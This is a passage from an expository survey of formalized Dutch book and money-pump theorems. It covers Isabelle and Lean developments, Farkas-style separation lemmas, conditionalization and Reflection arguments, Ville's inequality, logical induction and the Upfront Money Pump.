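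*Suppes’ Theorem For Probability Logic* (Doty, 2026) gives a different reason to stop at finite additivity. The formulas of propositional logic with infinitely many variables form a countable Boolean algebra without atoms, meaning that any consistent formula follows from a strictly stronger consistent one. By a theorem of Horn and Tarski, no countably additive probability exists on such an algebra. Doty concludes that requiring countable additivity would rule out the usual way of representing propositions in software.

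The obstacle arises only if an infinite "or" is read as the strongest single formula that follows from each of its members. Ordinary probability theory reads it as a union of sets of outcomes, and the standard model of infinitely many coin tosses gives probabilities to the same formulas without this problem. Doty doesn't intend the argument as a general case against countable additivity.

### Doty's Isabelle entry

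*Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) builds on that definition of probability. The entry models a market in bets that each pay $1 or nothing. An order consists of a proposition and a price. A trader's strategy consists of a list of bids, each to buy one bet, and a list of asks, each to sell one. A trader can repeat an order in a list, which amounts to whole-number stakes. Bids and asks have their own prices, so a trader's buying and selling prices can differ. All the orders in a strategy go through together, so the model does not address whether someone would accept each one separately.

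Doty represents the possible cases as possibility functions, which mark each proposition as true or not true. A possibility function must mark every theorem of the logic as true and contradiction as not true. If it marks φ and "if φ then ψ" as true, it must also mark ψ as true, and for every φ it must mark φ or its negation as true. Doty proves that these functions correspond exactly to maximally consistent sets, which are consistent sets of propositions that become inconsistent if any other proposition is added. The definition works for any logic that satisfies a short list of classical axioms. R. Sherman Lehman's original version of the theorem covered only propositional logic, and its proof used linear programming.

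A strategy's payoff in a given case is the sum of payout minus price over its bids, plus the sum of price minus payout over its asks. Selling a bet on φ at price *c* has the same payoff as buying a bet on "not φ" at 1 − *c*, because both gain *c* if φ is false and lose 1 − *c* if it is true. So any strategy is equivalent to one that only buys, whose payoff is the number of true propositions on its list minus the total price.

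This turns finding the best case into MaxSAT, the problem of finding the largest number of propositions on a list that can be true together. The maximum payoff is this number minus the total price. If the maximum is negative, the trader loses in every case. Converting every order to a sale gives the minimum payoff in the same way.

The entry opens with an example of four orders. Let A be "the NASDAQ will go up 1% by Friday" and B the same claim about the S&P 500. A trader can buy A for $0.40 and B for $0.50, and can sell "A and B" for $0.30 and "A or B" for $0.70. The trader receives $1.00, pays $0.90 and keeps the $0.10 difference, because the payouts cancel. If both claims are true, the trader collects $2 and owes $2. If only one is true, the trader collects $1 and owes $1, and if neither is true, the trader collects and owes nothing.

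The MaxSAT calculation gives the same result. Buying A for 0.40 is equivalent to selling "not A" for 0.60, and buying B is equivalent to selling "not B" for 0.50, so the trader is selling four bets, on "not A", "not B", "A and B" and "A or B", for a total of 2.10. Exactly two of these propositions are true in every case, so the MaxSAT value is 2 and the minimum payoff is 0.10. Anyone who took the other side of all four trades would lose 0.10 for certain, but the quotes could come from four different people, each with coherent credences.

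The theorem `coherence_correspondence`, in the theory file *Arbitrage_Probability_Correspondence*, is that a strategy has a negative maximum payoff if and only if, for every probability *P*,

(sum of *P* over the bids) + (total price of the asks) < (sum of *P* over the asks) + (total price of the bids).

Moving all terms to one side shows that the inequality means the expected payoff under *P* is negative. Despite its name, the theorem characterizes strategies that are sure to lose.

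Each possible case corresponds to a probability that takes only the values 0 and 1. If the expected payoff is negative under all probabilities, it is negative under these, so the trader loses in every case. Conversely, if the trader loses in every case, the expected payoff is negative under all probabilities, because an average of payoffs can't exceed the largest. Doty's proof reaches this result through MaxSAT and a collapse theorem, by which such an inequality holds for all probabilities if it holds for those that take only the values 0 and 1.

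Doty notes that the questions this reduction produces are coNP-hard, so no known method answers all of them quickly as the lists grow. An agent with many prices on complicated propositions could therefore be open to a sure loss that neither it nor any bookmaker has a practical way to find.

### From lists of orders to a credence function

Doty's theorem determines whether a given strategy must lose, whereas the Dutch book theorem determines whether a losing strategy exists for an agent's given prices. Only half of the Dutch book theorem follows immediately from what Doty proved.

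That half is the converse. Suppose every price in a strategy comes from one probability *P*. The total price of the asks is then the sum of *P* over the asks, and likewise for the bids. Both sides of Doty's inequality become the sum of *P* over all the orders, so the strict inequality fails for this *P*. By `coherence_correspondence`, the maximum payoff isn't negative, so the agent avoids a loss in at least one possible case. The Isabelle proof should take only a few lines.

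The forward half requires constructing a losing strategy from incoherent prices. If the agent prices every formula of the language, Negri's one-unit stakes are enough, along with a sale at any negative price, and the proof is a short check of each axiom. If the agent prices only some propositions, as in the example with a missing price for "A or B", the proof needs the separation theorem or an equivalent. This gives real stakes, which the proof then replaces with rational stakes and multiplies by a common denominator to get integers. A stake of 3 becomes three copies of a bid, and a stake of −2 becomes two copies of an ask. The last step is to prove that the payoff of these lists of bids and asks, by Doty's definition, is the product *s* · (*v* − *q*) from the geometric proof.

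Doty makes clear that the entry aims to link trading strategies, inequalities and MaxSAT, not to argue that rational people should have probabilistic credences, so none of this is a flaw in it.

### The asset-pricing theorem and strict coherence

Doty calls the connection between this work and the fundamental theorem of asset pricing "purely superficial". *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) takes the opposite view, that de Finetti's theorem and the asset-pricing theorem are the same mathematical alternative, applied to beliefs in one case and prices in the other. The difference in market models supports Doty's view, since the asset-pricing theorem has no order book and ignores how orders combine. But the forward half of the Dutch book theorem needs the same kind of argument that proves the asset-pricing theorem.

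*A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) describes formal-mathfin as a Lean library of 804 results, each with a label for how fully it is proved. The library has a version of the Dutch book theorem for bets made at one time, with finitely many assets, finitely many cases and one period. An arbitrage is defined as a portfolio that never loses and gains in at least one case. The theorem `hasEMM_multi_iff_not_hasArbitrage` is that no arbitrage exists if and only if some probability gives every case a positive weight and makes every asset's average gain zero.

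To apply the theorem to bets, let the gain on asset *i* be *v*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ. A bookmaker's arbitrage is then a weak Dutch book against the agent, and the agent's prices allow no weak Dutch book if and only if they come from a probability that gives every possible case a positive weight. Such prices are called strictly coherent. The substitution should be easy in Lean, so formal-mathfin is very close to having a theorem about betting, though a stricter one than the textbook version.

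The Dutch book theorem and the asset-pricing theorem give different results when an agent prices a possible event at 0. Suppose the agent prices rain at 0 and no rain at 1. These prices match the probability that makes rain impossible, so by the Dutch book theorem the agent can't be made to lose for certain. But a bookmaker can take a bet on rain for free, which can't lose money and pays off if it rains. The prices therefore allow an arbitrage, and no probability that matches them gives rain a positive weight. Citing the asset-pricing theorem as a formalized Dutch book theorem would mean classing these prices as incoherent, although they are coherent by the textbook theorem.

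Doty's entry has a similar ambiguity. Its introduction describes pure arbitrages as strategies that never lose and sometimes gain, but the theorem `arbitrageur_correspondence` is about strategies that gain in every case.

Strict coherence can be impossible to meet when there are infinitely many cases, though it may look like the better standard because giving away a bet that might pay out seems foolish. At most *k* mutually exclusive events can each have a probability of 1/*k* or more, so only countably many can have a positive probability. If a dart could land on any point of a board, nearly all of the points must get a probability of 0.

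For one period, formal-mathfin also proves the theorem on an arbitrary probability space, where a reference probability *P* determines which events to ignore. If rain has probability 0 under *P*, a free bet on rain is not an arbitrage. *P* therefore has the same role as the list of possible cases in the finite theorem and does not represent the agent's credences.

Coelho proves this version without separation, by finding the portfolio that minimizes the average of log(1 + e^*g*), where *g* is the portfolio's gain. If there is no arbitrage, a minimum exists. The slope there is zero in every direction, so the gains average to zero under certain positive weights, and scaling those weights to sum to 1 gives the new probability. For a single bet on rain at 0.6, the gain is 0.4 if it rains and −0.6 if it doesn't, and the method gives 0.6/(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.6 as the probability of rain. Coelho's multi-period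 theorems concern trading over time, so they belong with sequential bets.

### Which formalized lemmas would finish the proof

The library's own page, *formal-mathfin*, traces the finite asset-pricing theorem to lemmas in `ConvexDuality.lean`. Two of these lemmas look useful for the textbook theorem. Both concern a closed convex cone, which is a closed convex set that contains every nonnegative multiple of each of its points.

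The first lemma, `exists_pos_separating_of_cone_disjoint_simplex`, applies to a cone that contains no probability vector (a list of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1). It gives strictly positive weights under which no point of the cone has a positive weighted sum. The lemma yields strict coherence when applied to the set of gains available at the agent's prices. It doesn't yield the textbook theorem, because its hypothesis is too strong. If the price of a bet on rain is 0, buying one gains 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Since (1, 0) is a probability vector, the lemma doesn't apply, even though the agent faces no sure loss.

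The second lemma, `exists_separating_of_not_mem_cone`, fits much better. It separates a single point from a closed convex cone that contains the origin. To use it, add a final coordinate of 1 to every truth vector and to the prices, and take the cone of all nonnegative combinations of the extended truth vectors. If the extended price vector were in the cone, the last coordinate would force the weights to add up to 1, and the prices would lie in the hull. So when the prices don't extend to a probability, the point is outside the cone, and the lemma provides numbers (*s*, *t*) with

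*s* · *v* + *t* ≤ 0 for every truth vector *v*, and *s* · *q* + *t* > 0.

Subtracting gives *s* · (*v* − *q*) < 0 in every case, which is a Dutch book. In the rain example, the extended truth vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the extended prices are (0.6, 0.6, 1). The numbers (1, 1, −1) work because their dot product is 0 with both truth vectors and 0.2 with the prices.

The lemma requires a closed cone, so the proof still needs a step showing that the cone is closed. Cones generated by finitely many vectors are always closed, but Coelho reports that the version of mathlib that formal-mathfin uses doesn't contain that fact. The same fact is also needed to prove a formal-mathfin theorem about the cheapest portfolio that covers a given payout. The Lean community's documentation of mathlib lists a Farkas lemma for cones in a Hilbert space, but that lemma's cones are closed by definition,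 so using it would still require proving that the cone is closed.

One could prove that this particular cone is closed, which is easier because every generator has a final coordinate of 1. It is shorter to skip cones and apply mathlib's geometric Hahn–Banach theorem to the price vector and the hull. The hull of finitely many points is compact, so it meets the conditions for strict separation.

For whole-number stakes, the best tool is probably a different Lean development. Dvorak and Kolmogorov (2024), in *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions*, prove several versions of Farkas' lemma without any topology, so the question of closedness doesn't arise. Their theorem `equalityFarkas` is that, for any matrix *M* and vector *b*, exactly one of these exists:

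- a vector *x* with no negative entries such that *Mx* = *b*
- a vector *y* such that *M*ᵀ*y* has no negative entries and *b* · *y* < 0

Let the columns of *M* be the extended truth vectors and let *b* be the extended prices. Then *x* is a probability distribution over the cases that matches the prices. If no such *x* exists, the entries of *y* except the last are winning stakes for the bookmaker, and reversing their signs gives the agent's Dutch book. At prices of 0.6 and 0.6, *y* = (−1, −1, 1) satisfies the conditions because *M*ᵀ*y* is (0, 0) and *b* · *y* is −0.2. The agent's stakes are then 1 and 1.

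The theorem holds over any linearly ordered field, including the rational numbers. If the prices are rational, the theorem gives rational stakes, which can be multiplied by a common denominator to get whole numbers. Irrational prices also require replacing the real stakes with nearby rational ones. Dvorak and Kolmogorov's second version of the theorem, for inequalities, covers agents with separate buying and selling prices.

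Someone working in Lean therefore already has the hard lemma and would mainly need to define cases, orders and payoffs. Someone extending Doty's entry already has those definitions but can't import the Lean lemmas, so they would have to find or prove a separation theorem in Isabelle.

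## Bets offered over time: updating and sequential betting

The Dutch book theorem for bets made at one time doesn't constrain how an agent's credences change over time. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 on Monday that it will rain on Saturday, and credence 0.1 on Tuesday. If its prices on each day are coherent, nobody can make a Dutch book from one day's bets, even if the agent learned nothing in between. To exploit the change, a bookmaker has to trade on both days.

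### A Dutch book against an update plan

The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization. An agent that learns only E should move its credence in H to its earlier conditional credence P(H | E), which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Vineberg's encyclopedia entry credits the Dutch book argument for this rule to David Lewis, although Paul Teller published it first, in 1973.

Suppose that P(E) = 0.5 and P(H | E) = 0.6, but the agent plans to have a credence of only 0.5 in H if it learns E. Before anyone knows whether E is true, the bookmaker sells the agent a conditional bet on H for 0.6. The bet pays 1 if E and H are both true, pays nothing if only E is true, and returns the 0.6 if E is false. For 0.05, the bookmaker also sells the agent a bet that pays 0.1 if E is true. If E turns out to be true, the bookmaker buys a bet on H from the agent for 0.5.

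| Agent's gain | E is false | E is true |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet on H, bought for 0.6 | 0 | −0.6, plus 1 if H is true |
| Bet of 0.1 on E, bought for 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bet on H, sold for 0.5 | no sale | 0.5, minus 1 if H is true |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The conditional bet is fair at 0.6 because it combines two ordinary bets that cost 0.3 each. One pays 1 if H and E are both true, and the other pays 0.6 if E is false. Without the small bet on E, the agent would lose 0.1 if E is true and nothing otherwise, which is only a weak Dutch book. With that bet, an agent with planned credence *q* has a sure loss of (P(H | E) − *q*) × P(E). If *q* is above P(H | E), the bookmaker reverses all the bets.

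Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, that an agent that conditionalizes is safe from such strategies. The reason is simple when there are finitely many cases. Every bet has an expected gain of zero under the agent's credences at the time of the offer. Whatever E the agent learns, its new credences are the old ones conditional on E, so the later bets average zero over the cases where E is true, weighted by the original P. The total therefore averages zero under P however the bookmaker picks the later bets, so it can't be negative in every case.

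An author could state both directions for one planned update like this, writing `e` for the price of E, `g` for the price of "H and E" and `q` for the planned credence:

```lean
theorem planned_update (e g q : ℝ)
    (he₀ : 0 ≤ e) (he₁ : e ≤ 1) (hq₀ : 0 ≤ q) (hq₁ : q ≤ 1) :
    g = q * e ↔ ¬ ∃ a b c : ℝ,
      a * (1 - e) + b * (1 - g) + c * (1 - q) < 0 ∧  -- E and H
      a * (1 - e) - b * g - c * q < 0 ∧              -- E, not H
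      -a * e - b * g < 0                             -- not E
```

The stake `a` is on E, `b` is on "H and E", and `c` is on H in the later bet. If `g` differs from `q * e`, let *s* = *g* − *qe*. Then the stakes `a` = −*qs*, `b` = *s* and `c` = −*s* lose *s*² in all three cases. If *g* = *qe*, the average of the three totals with weights *qe*, (1 − *q*)*e* and 1 − *e* is zero.

If `e` is 0, then `g` and `q * e` are both 0, so the theorem lets the agent plan any credence for evidence to which it gives credence 0. According to Vineberg, Rescorla has extended the rule to such evidence and proved a Dutch book theorem and converse for it. Similar results hold for Richard Jeffrey's rule, which covers experiences that change the agent's credence in E without making E certain, say from 0.5 to 0.8. Jeffrey's rule keeps the credences conditional on E and on "not E" fixed. Armendt constructed the Dutch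 book against an agent that plans otherwise, and Skyrms again proved the converse.

### What the statement has to fix

The three inequalities assume that the agent always finds out whether E is true. If E could be true without the agent learning it, the bookmaker might never get to buy back the bet on H. An agent that paid 0.65 for the first two bets and kept them would collect 1.1 if E and H were both true.

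The things an agent might learn also have to exclude one another. Vineberg reports Gallow's result that an agent who conditionalizes can be open to a Dutch book when they overlap. For example, suppose a card is red, blue or green with equal probability, and a friend truthfully tells the agent either "not green" or "not red". Conditionalizing on either statement raises the agent's credence in blue from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookmaker who knows this buys a bet on blue from the agent for 1/3 and sells it back for 1/2. The agent can avoid the loss by conditionalizing on the fact that the friend made that statement. If the friend chooses between the two statements at random when the card is blue, the credence in blue stays at 1/3. In Lean, an author can rule out overlaps by representing the evidence as a function from cases to observations, since each case then produces exactly one observation.

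The order of the quantifiers matters too. In `planned_update`, the stakes come after `q`, so the bookmaker knows the plan before making the first offer. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the argument fails without this knowledge. Suppose the bookmaker knows only that the agent's credence in H after learning E will be either 0.5 or 0.7. No strategy guarantees a profit, even if the bookmaker sees the new credence before the last offer. If the two credences are equally likely, and H is true 50% of the time after the first and 70% of the time after the second, every bet has an average profit of zero. The argument therefore counts, at most, against having a definite plan to depart from conditionalization, and doesn't apply to an agent with no plan.

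The bookmaker's later stake, `c`, is a single number, so it can't depend on whether H is true. If it could, the bookmaker would buy bets on H when H is true and sell them when it is false, and would beat everybody. Theorems about many periods prevent this with a filtration, which is a record of what is known at each date that can only grow, and with predictable stakes, which depend only on what is known before the outcome. The theorem statement also has to fix whose knowledge the filtration represents, because a bookmaker with better information than the agent can beat coherent prices without the agent being irrational.

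In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake Beauty on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails, and they erase Beauty's memory of each awakening. Christopher Hitchcock noticed that if Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2 on waking, a bookmaker who goes through the same experiment, and so knows no more than Beauty, can guarantee a profit. On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet paying 3 on tails for 1.5, and at each awakening a bet paying 2 on heads for 1. If the coin lands heads, Beauty loses 1.5 on the Sunday bet and gains 1 on the Monday bet, for a net loss of 0.5. If it lands tails, Beauty gains 1.5 on the Sunday bet and loses 1 at each of the two awakenings, again for a net loss of 0.5.

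Hitchcock concludes that Beauty's credence should drop to 1/3. Vineberg objects that the extra bet is offered only when it is certain to lose, so the loss may come more from the timing of the offers than from Beauty's credences. A formal model with a fixed number of offers would exclude the example without resolving this disagreement.

### Agents that foresee the second offer

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that an agent who knows the bookmaker's plan can work out that buying the first two bets leads to a sure loss of 0.05, and so refuse them. The objection does not affect `planned_update`, which is only about whether certain stakes exist. But a theorem showing that the agent actually pays would need a model of how it chooses when it foresees later offers (naive, sophisticated or resolute choice).

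The bookmaker can guarantee a profit even from an agent that foresees every bet. Suppose the bookmaker will offer 0.5 for a bet on H whenever E occurs, whether or not the agent bought anything earlier, and the agent knows it will accept. By the agent's present credences, that sale has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the agent refuses the first two bets, it gains 0.5 when E is true and H is false, and loses 0.5 when both are true. Buying them replaces this gamble with a sure loss of 0.05. An agent that values money linearly is indifferent between the two, so a discount of 0.01 is enough to make it buy the bets. It then loses 0.04 for certain.

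A conditionalizer would refuse to sell for 0.5 and lose nothing. An agent that could commit today to refusing tomorrow's offer would also lose nothing, and the agent in the example should be willing to pay up to 0.05 for that ability. This version of the argument works against agents that predict their later choices but can't control them, and a formal version has to state that lack of control as a hypothesis.

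Another reply treats the Dutch book as a symptom of a conflict in the agent's attitudes, so it doesn't matter whether the agent refuses the bets. Vineberg grants that planning to violate conditionalization involves a tension, but thinks violating the probability axioms is closer to inconsistency. The agent's present conditional credence is 0.6, while the 0.5 is only the credence it expects to have later. If this reply is right, `planned_update` contains all the mathematics the argument needs, and the remaining work is philosophical.

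### The dispute over reflection

Van Fraassen used the same bets to defend a much more controversial principle, Reflection. It requires that an agent's credence in H, conditional on later having credence *r* in H, be *r*. To get the Dutch book, let E be "tomorrow my credence in H will be 0.5" and suppose the agent's credence in H conditional on E is 0.6. The bookmaker makes the same offers as before and collects 0.05. A proof of the updating theorem therefore also proves this one, though many philosophers accept the argument for updating and reject the argument for Reflection.

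The counterexamples to Reflection are cases where a person has good reason to distrust their future credences. William Talbott imagines someone who eats spaghetti about one night in ten and had it last night. Their credence that they had it is 0.99 now, but in a year they will have forgotten, and it will be about 0.1. If they are certain of this, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on last night's spaghetti for 0.99 and buy it back in a year for 0.1, so they lose 0.89 through ordinary forgetting. In David Christensen's example, a drug will convince a person in an hour that they can fly, and Reflection would require them to take that future belief seriously now.

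Hitchcock points out that the bookmaker may need to know something the forgetful diner doesn't. If the diner hadn't eaten spaghetti, their credence would rise from about 0.01 to 0.1, and the bookmaker would have to trade the other way. So the right trade in a year's time depends on what the diner has forgotten. Models with a filtration exclude this case because nobody forgets in them. Vineberg notes that Hitchcock's point doesn't apply to the drug case, since the person and the bookmaker both know everything relevant in advance.

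Rachael Briggs instead distinguishes the two cases by the worlds in which the agent loses money. An agent that doesn't conditionalize loses money on the bets in every possible world, whereas one that violates reflection can win in worlds where its credences differ from its actual ones. Briggs calls the first fault incoherence and the second mere self-doubt. Anna Mahtani replies that this test wrongly counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Formalizing the distinction means choosing whether the agent's later credence is a fixed parameter, as in `planned_update`, or varies from case to case.

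Richard Pettigrew argues that the agent's losses are due to a failure to conditionalize, because an agent that violates reflection can't follow that rule. Vineberg is unconvinced, since such an agent is open to a Dutch book whatever credences it later has, even if it has no update rule. Simon Huttegger accepts reflection as an ideal of consistency but thinks that in bad circumstances the best available credences may fall short of it. His view seems the most sensible way to describe the drug case. The person's future credences will be bad and the bookmaker can profit from the change, but revising today's credence to match them would make things worse.

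### Elga's two bets

In Adam Elga's example, a bookmaker offers an agent two bets on H, one right after the other, and the agent knows from the start that both are coming. The first bet loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false. The second wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. The agent gains 5 for certain by taking both bets and loses nothing by refusing both.

An agent with credence *p* in H expects 15 − 25*p* from the first bet and 25*p* − 10 from the second. It accepts the first if *p* is below 0.6 and the second if *p* is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. Now suppose the agent has a range of credences from 0.3 to 0.7 instead of a single one. Each bet then has an expected value anywhere from −2.5 to 7.5. Under a common rule for such agents, it may refuse a bet if some of its expected values are negative. If it refuses both bets, it misses the guaranteed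 gain of 5 from accepting both.

An agent that refuses both bets ends with what it started with, so it has not been Dutch-booked. Its prices are also coherent by the weaker theorem that allows separate buying and selling prices. To call the refusals irrational, Elga needs the principle that a rational agent does not make a series of choices if it knew all along that another available series would leave it better off in every case.

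Someone who thinks rational agents can have ranges of credence could reject that principle, arguing that each refusal was permissible when it was made. They could also accept the principle and say that refusing the first bet obliges the agent to take the second. But then the agent's answer to the second bet depends on an earlier offer that no longer affects what it can win or lose. Anyone formalizing the argument also has to choose between "the agent may refuse both" and "the agent must refuse both", because the rule also allows this agent to take the 5.

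### Betting with no last round

If betting can go on forever, even coherent prices may look exploitable. Suppose an agent prices heads at 0.5 on every toss of a fair coin and so accepts any bet at even money. The bookmaker bets 1 on heads, doubles the stake after each loss and stops after the first win. If heads first comes up on toss *n*, the bookmaker has lost 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 on the earlier tosses and wins 2ⁿ⁻¹ on this one, for a profit of 1. Heads eventually comes up with probability 1, so the agent almost surely loses 1.

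The only exception is an endless run of tails, which has probability 0. If a Dutch book must make the agent lose in every case, this exception means the bets are not a Dutch book. But theorems on general probability spaces, including Coelho's on asset pricing, ignore events of probability 0. If one of them allowed unlimited betting on these terms, the correct price for a fair coin would count as exploitable.

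The strategy works only if the bookmaker has unlimited credit. A bookmaker with 1,023 to lose can cover ten losses in a row, so the strategy wins 1 with probability 1023/1024 and loses 1,023 with probability 1/1024, which averages zero. Capping the stakes would not fix the problem, because a bookmaker who bets 1 on every toss and stops when 1 ahead also succeeds with probability 1, but may have to go arbitrarily far into debt first.

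The general result, Ville's inequality, is about martingales. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value. The bookmaker's wealth is a martingale if every bet is at a fair price and the stakes depend only on the past. If that wealth starts at 1 and can never fall below 0, the probability that it ever reaches *b* is at most 1/*b*. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces the inequality to Jean Ville's work of 1939.

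To prove the inequality, suppose the bookmaker stops on reaching *b*. The average wealth after *n* rounds is still 1, and it is at least *b* times the probability of having stopped by then. That probability is therefore at most 1/*b* for every *n*, and so in the limit. A bookmaker with credit of *L* who wants to win 1 must multiply the starting amount by (*L* + 1)/*L*, so the probability of success is at most *L*/(*L* + 1). With credit of 1,023, the bound is 1023/1024, which doubling achieves exactly. The inequality also holds for supermartingales, whose expected next value can be lower than the present one, as when a bookmaker pays slightly more than the fair price. *The Exact Ville Identity* (De la Pena and Klass, 2026) replaces the bound with an exact identity.

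Limiting the bookmaker to finite credit makes a converse possible for endless betting. If an agent's prices come from one probability by conditionalizing, no such bookmaker can win a fixed amount from it almost surely.

### The exploitation criterion in logical induction

Logical induction uses a similar limit for agents that can't work out every consequence of what they know. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every arithmetical sentence, and a slow process reveals more and more theorems. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if false.

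Garrabrant et al. (2020), in *Logical induction*, require that no trader whose strategy is computable in polynomial time exploit these prices. On each day, the trader's cash and shares have a value under each assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems revealed so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, are bounded below but not above, meaning that it can make unlimited profits with limited credit.

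Suppose a trader bets on sentences that are priced at 0.5 and turn out true or false like tosses of a fair coin. It doubles its stake after each loss and returns to its original stake after each win, so its profits grow without limit. But it doesn't count as exploiting the market, because longer and longer losing runs keep turning up and its debts have no limit either.

The criterion is much more lenient than the one-time theorem. A logical inductor can price a provable sentence at 0.5 until it has enough evidence, even though a bookmaker with the proof could make a Dutch book at that price. But it can't repeat the same kind of mistake indefinitely. Suppose φ implies ψ and, after the implication has been proved, the price of φ exceeds the price of ψ by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days. A trader that sells φ and buys ψ on each of those days makes at least 0.1 each time without risk, so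 it exploits the market. A logical inductor's prices must therefore become coherent in the limit.

Garrabrant et al. also use the credit limit in their construction. They list all possible traders, cut each one off before its losses could exceed a budget, and combine the results into a single trader. Each day they choose prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. A formal version would need a definition of polynomial-time traders, a fixed-point theorem to find the prices, and a proof that the budgets don't stop any trader that would otherwise have exploited the market.

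### What has been checked for several periods

The asset-pricing library *formal-mathfin* contains much of the theory of betting over several dates, in the language of finance. The price of an asset on each date can be read as the agent's credence in some proposition on that date. Under an equivalent martingale measure, each credence then equals the expected value of the next one.

Coelho proves in Lean that if such a measure exists, no predictable strategy with bounded stakes and a finite horizon is an arbitrage. The proof covers any probability space and any finite number of assets. If an agent conditionalizes on growing information, its credences form a martingale under its own probability, which is a standard fact in mathlib. So a version of Skyrms's converse that ignores events of probability 0 should take only a few more lines of Lean.

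The other direction, `ftap_discrete`, covers finitely many cases and dates but only one asset, which is not enough for the Lewis–Teller argument. Suppose the agent's initial credences are 0.5 in E and 0.4 in H, with P(H | not E) = 0.2, and it plans to move its credence in H to 0.5 if it learns E and to 0.2 otherwise. Bets on H alone allow no arbitrage, because the expected next credence in H is still 0.4 if E has probability 2/3. But the agent prices a bet on E at 0.5, so a bookmaker who can trade in both bets can exploit it. The bookmaker sells the agent a bet on H for 0.4 and buys three-tenths of a bet on E for 0.15. Once the agent learns whether E is true, the bookmaker buys back the bet on H for 0.5 or 0.2, and the agent loses 0.05 either way.

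Coelho says that little in the proof would change for several assets, but that the library doesn't contain that version. For finitely many cases, there is an easier way to get it. An offer that the bookmaker makes only if E occurs is equivalent to a bet made at the start that pays nothing and costs nothing if E is false. An author can list every such offer as a separate bet and apply a theorem about bets made at one time to the list. The `dutch_book` statement already allows this, since it doesn't require payoffs to be 0 or 1. The library's one-period theorem for several assets would also work, but it would give the stricter result about weak Dutch books.

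On a general probability space, the library proves the multi-period theorem except for one step, which it assumes. Coelho shows that a market over several periods has no arbitrage if and only if no single period has arbitrage, given what is known at its start. He also shows how to multiply suitable weights for the separate periods into one martingale measure. The assumed step, `ConditionalOnePeriodFTAP`, is that every period without arbitrage has such a weight. The weight must be bounded, strictly positive and dependent only on what is known by the end of the period. Given what is known at the start, it must average 1 and make the weighted average of the next price equal to the current price.

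For one period with no prior information, the library proves that such a measure exists by minimizing a function. With prior information, each possible state of that information requires its own minimization, and the proof has to choose all the minimizers together in a measurable way so that the resulting weights can be averaged. The library assumes this step, which nobody has yet proved for it in Lean. The `#print axioms` command doesn't list the assumption, but Coelho labels the entries that depend on it as reduced cores, meaning results that prove less than their names suggest. In continuous time, the library proves only the easy direction, and only for strategies with finitely many trading dates.

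Lean already has most of what is needed to prove Ville's inequality, which applies to endless betting. Mathlib's *Optional stopping theorem (fair game theorem)* page includes Doob's maximal inequality, which bounds the probability that a nonnegative submartingale (one whose expected next value is never lower than the present one) reaches a given level within *n* rounds. Every martingale is a submartingale, so letting *n* go to infinity gives Ville's inequality for nonnegative martingales. The version for supermartingales needs a separate argument. *FormalSLT*, a Lean library for statistical learning theory, lists "Ville bounds" among its results on sequential inference, so it is the first place to look for a finished version. In Isabelle, Keskin (2024) formalized Doob's martingale convergence theorem.

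Statements about endless sequences of bets are easy to get wrong. Yang's *Formal-AVS* collects 60 Lean theorem statements about confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone looks at the data. This subject relies heavily on Ville's inequality. Seven automated provers attempted the 60 statements. The most successful, Harmonic's Aristotle, proved 53 and found that three of the remaining seven were false as stated. The other six provers had missed these errors.

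We found no formal version of logical induction. The class of traders would probably be the hardest part to state correctly, because if it is too small, the criterion is easy to satisfy, and if it includes every possible trader, no computable prices can satisfy it.

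## Money pumps for transitivity: choosing a model of choice over time

A money-pump theorem has to show that the agent pays. Proving this for an agent with the professor's cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) requires a decision tree, which sets out the choices in order with an outcome at the end of every path, and a rule for how the agent moves through it. Whether the agent loses money depends on the rule as much as on the preferences.

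### The simple pump fails against foresight

An agent that considers only the current swap makes all three of the dean's swaps, A for C, C for B and B for A. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, only the last swap carries a fee, which is enough for the argument. Let A− be A minus that fee, with the fee small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. Gustafsson calls A− a souring of A.

Backward induction shows why an agent with foresight would stop at C. At the third offer, the agent would have B and would swap it for A−. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A−, while declining it leaves the agent with C. The agent prefers C to A, and so presumably to A−, so it would decline. The first offer is then a choice between C and A, and the agent takes C and pays nothing.

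So a theorem in which the agent accepts all three swaps applies only to agents that don't look ahead. It gives no reason to fault the cyclic preferences, since an agent with the same preferences and a little foresight avoids the loss.

### A pump that works against foresight

*Money pump with foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) introduced the first pump that works against agents who use backward induction. The exploiter makes three offers in total, repeating any that the agent refuses. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) replaced it with the shorter Upfront Money Pump. The agent again holds A, and accepting any offer ends the trading.

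| Offer | Accepting gives | Declining leads to | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− | B | accepts, because it prefers A− to B |
| Second | B | C | accepts, because it prefers B to C |
| Third | C | A | accepts, because it prefers C to A |

The table has to be worked out from the bottom row up. The agent pays the fee at the first offer, although it could have kept A for free by declining all three offers. A longer cycle needs one more offer for each extra option. If the agent's preferences also hold despite one-cent differences at any price level, the agent will pay a million dollars at the first offer in a long enough tree.

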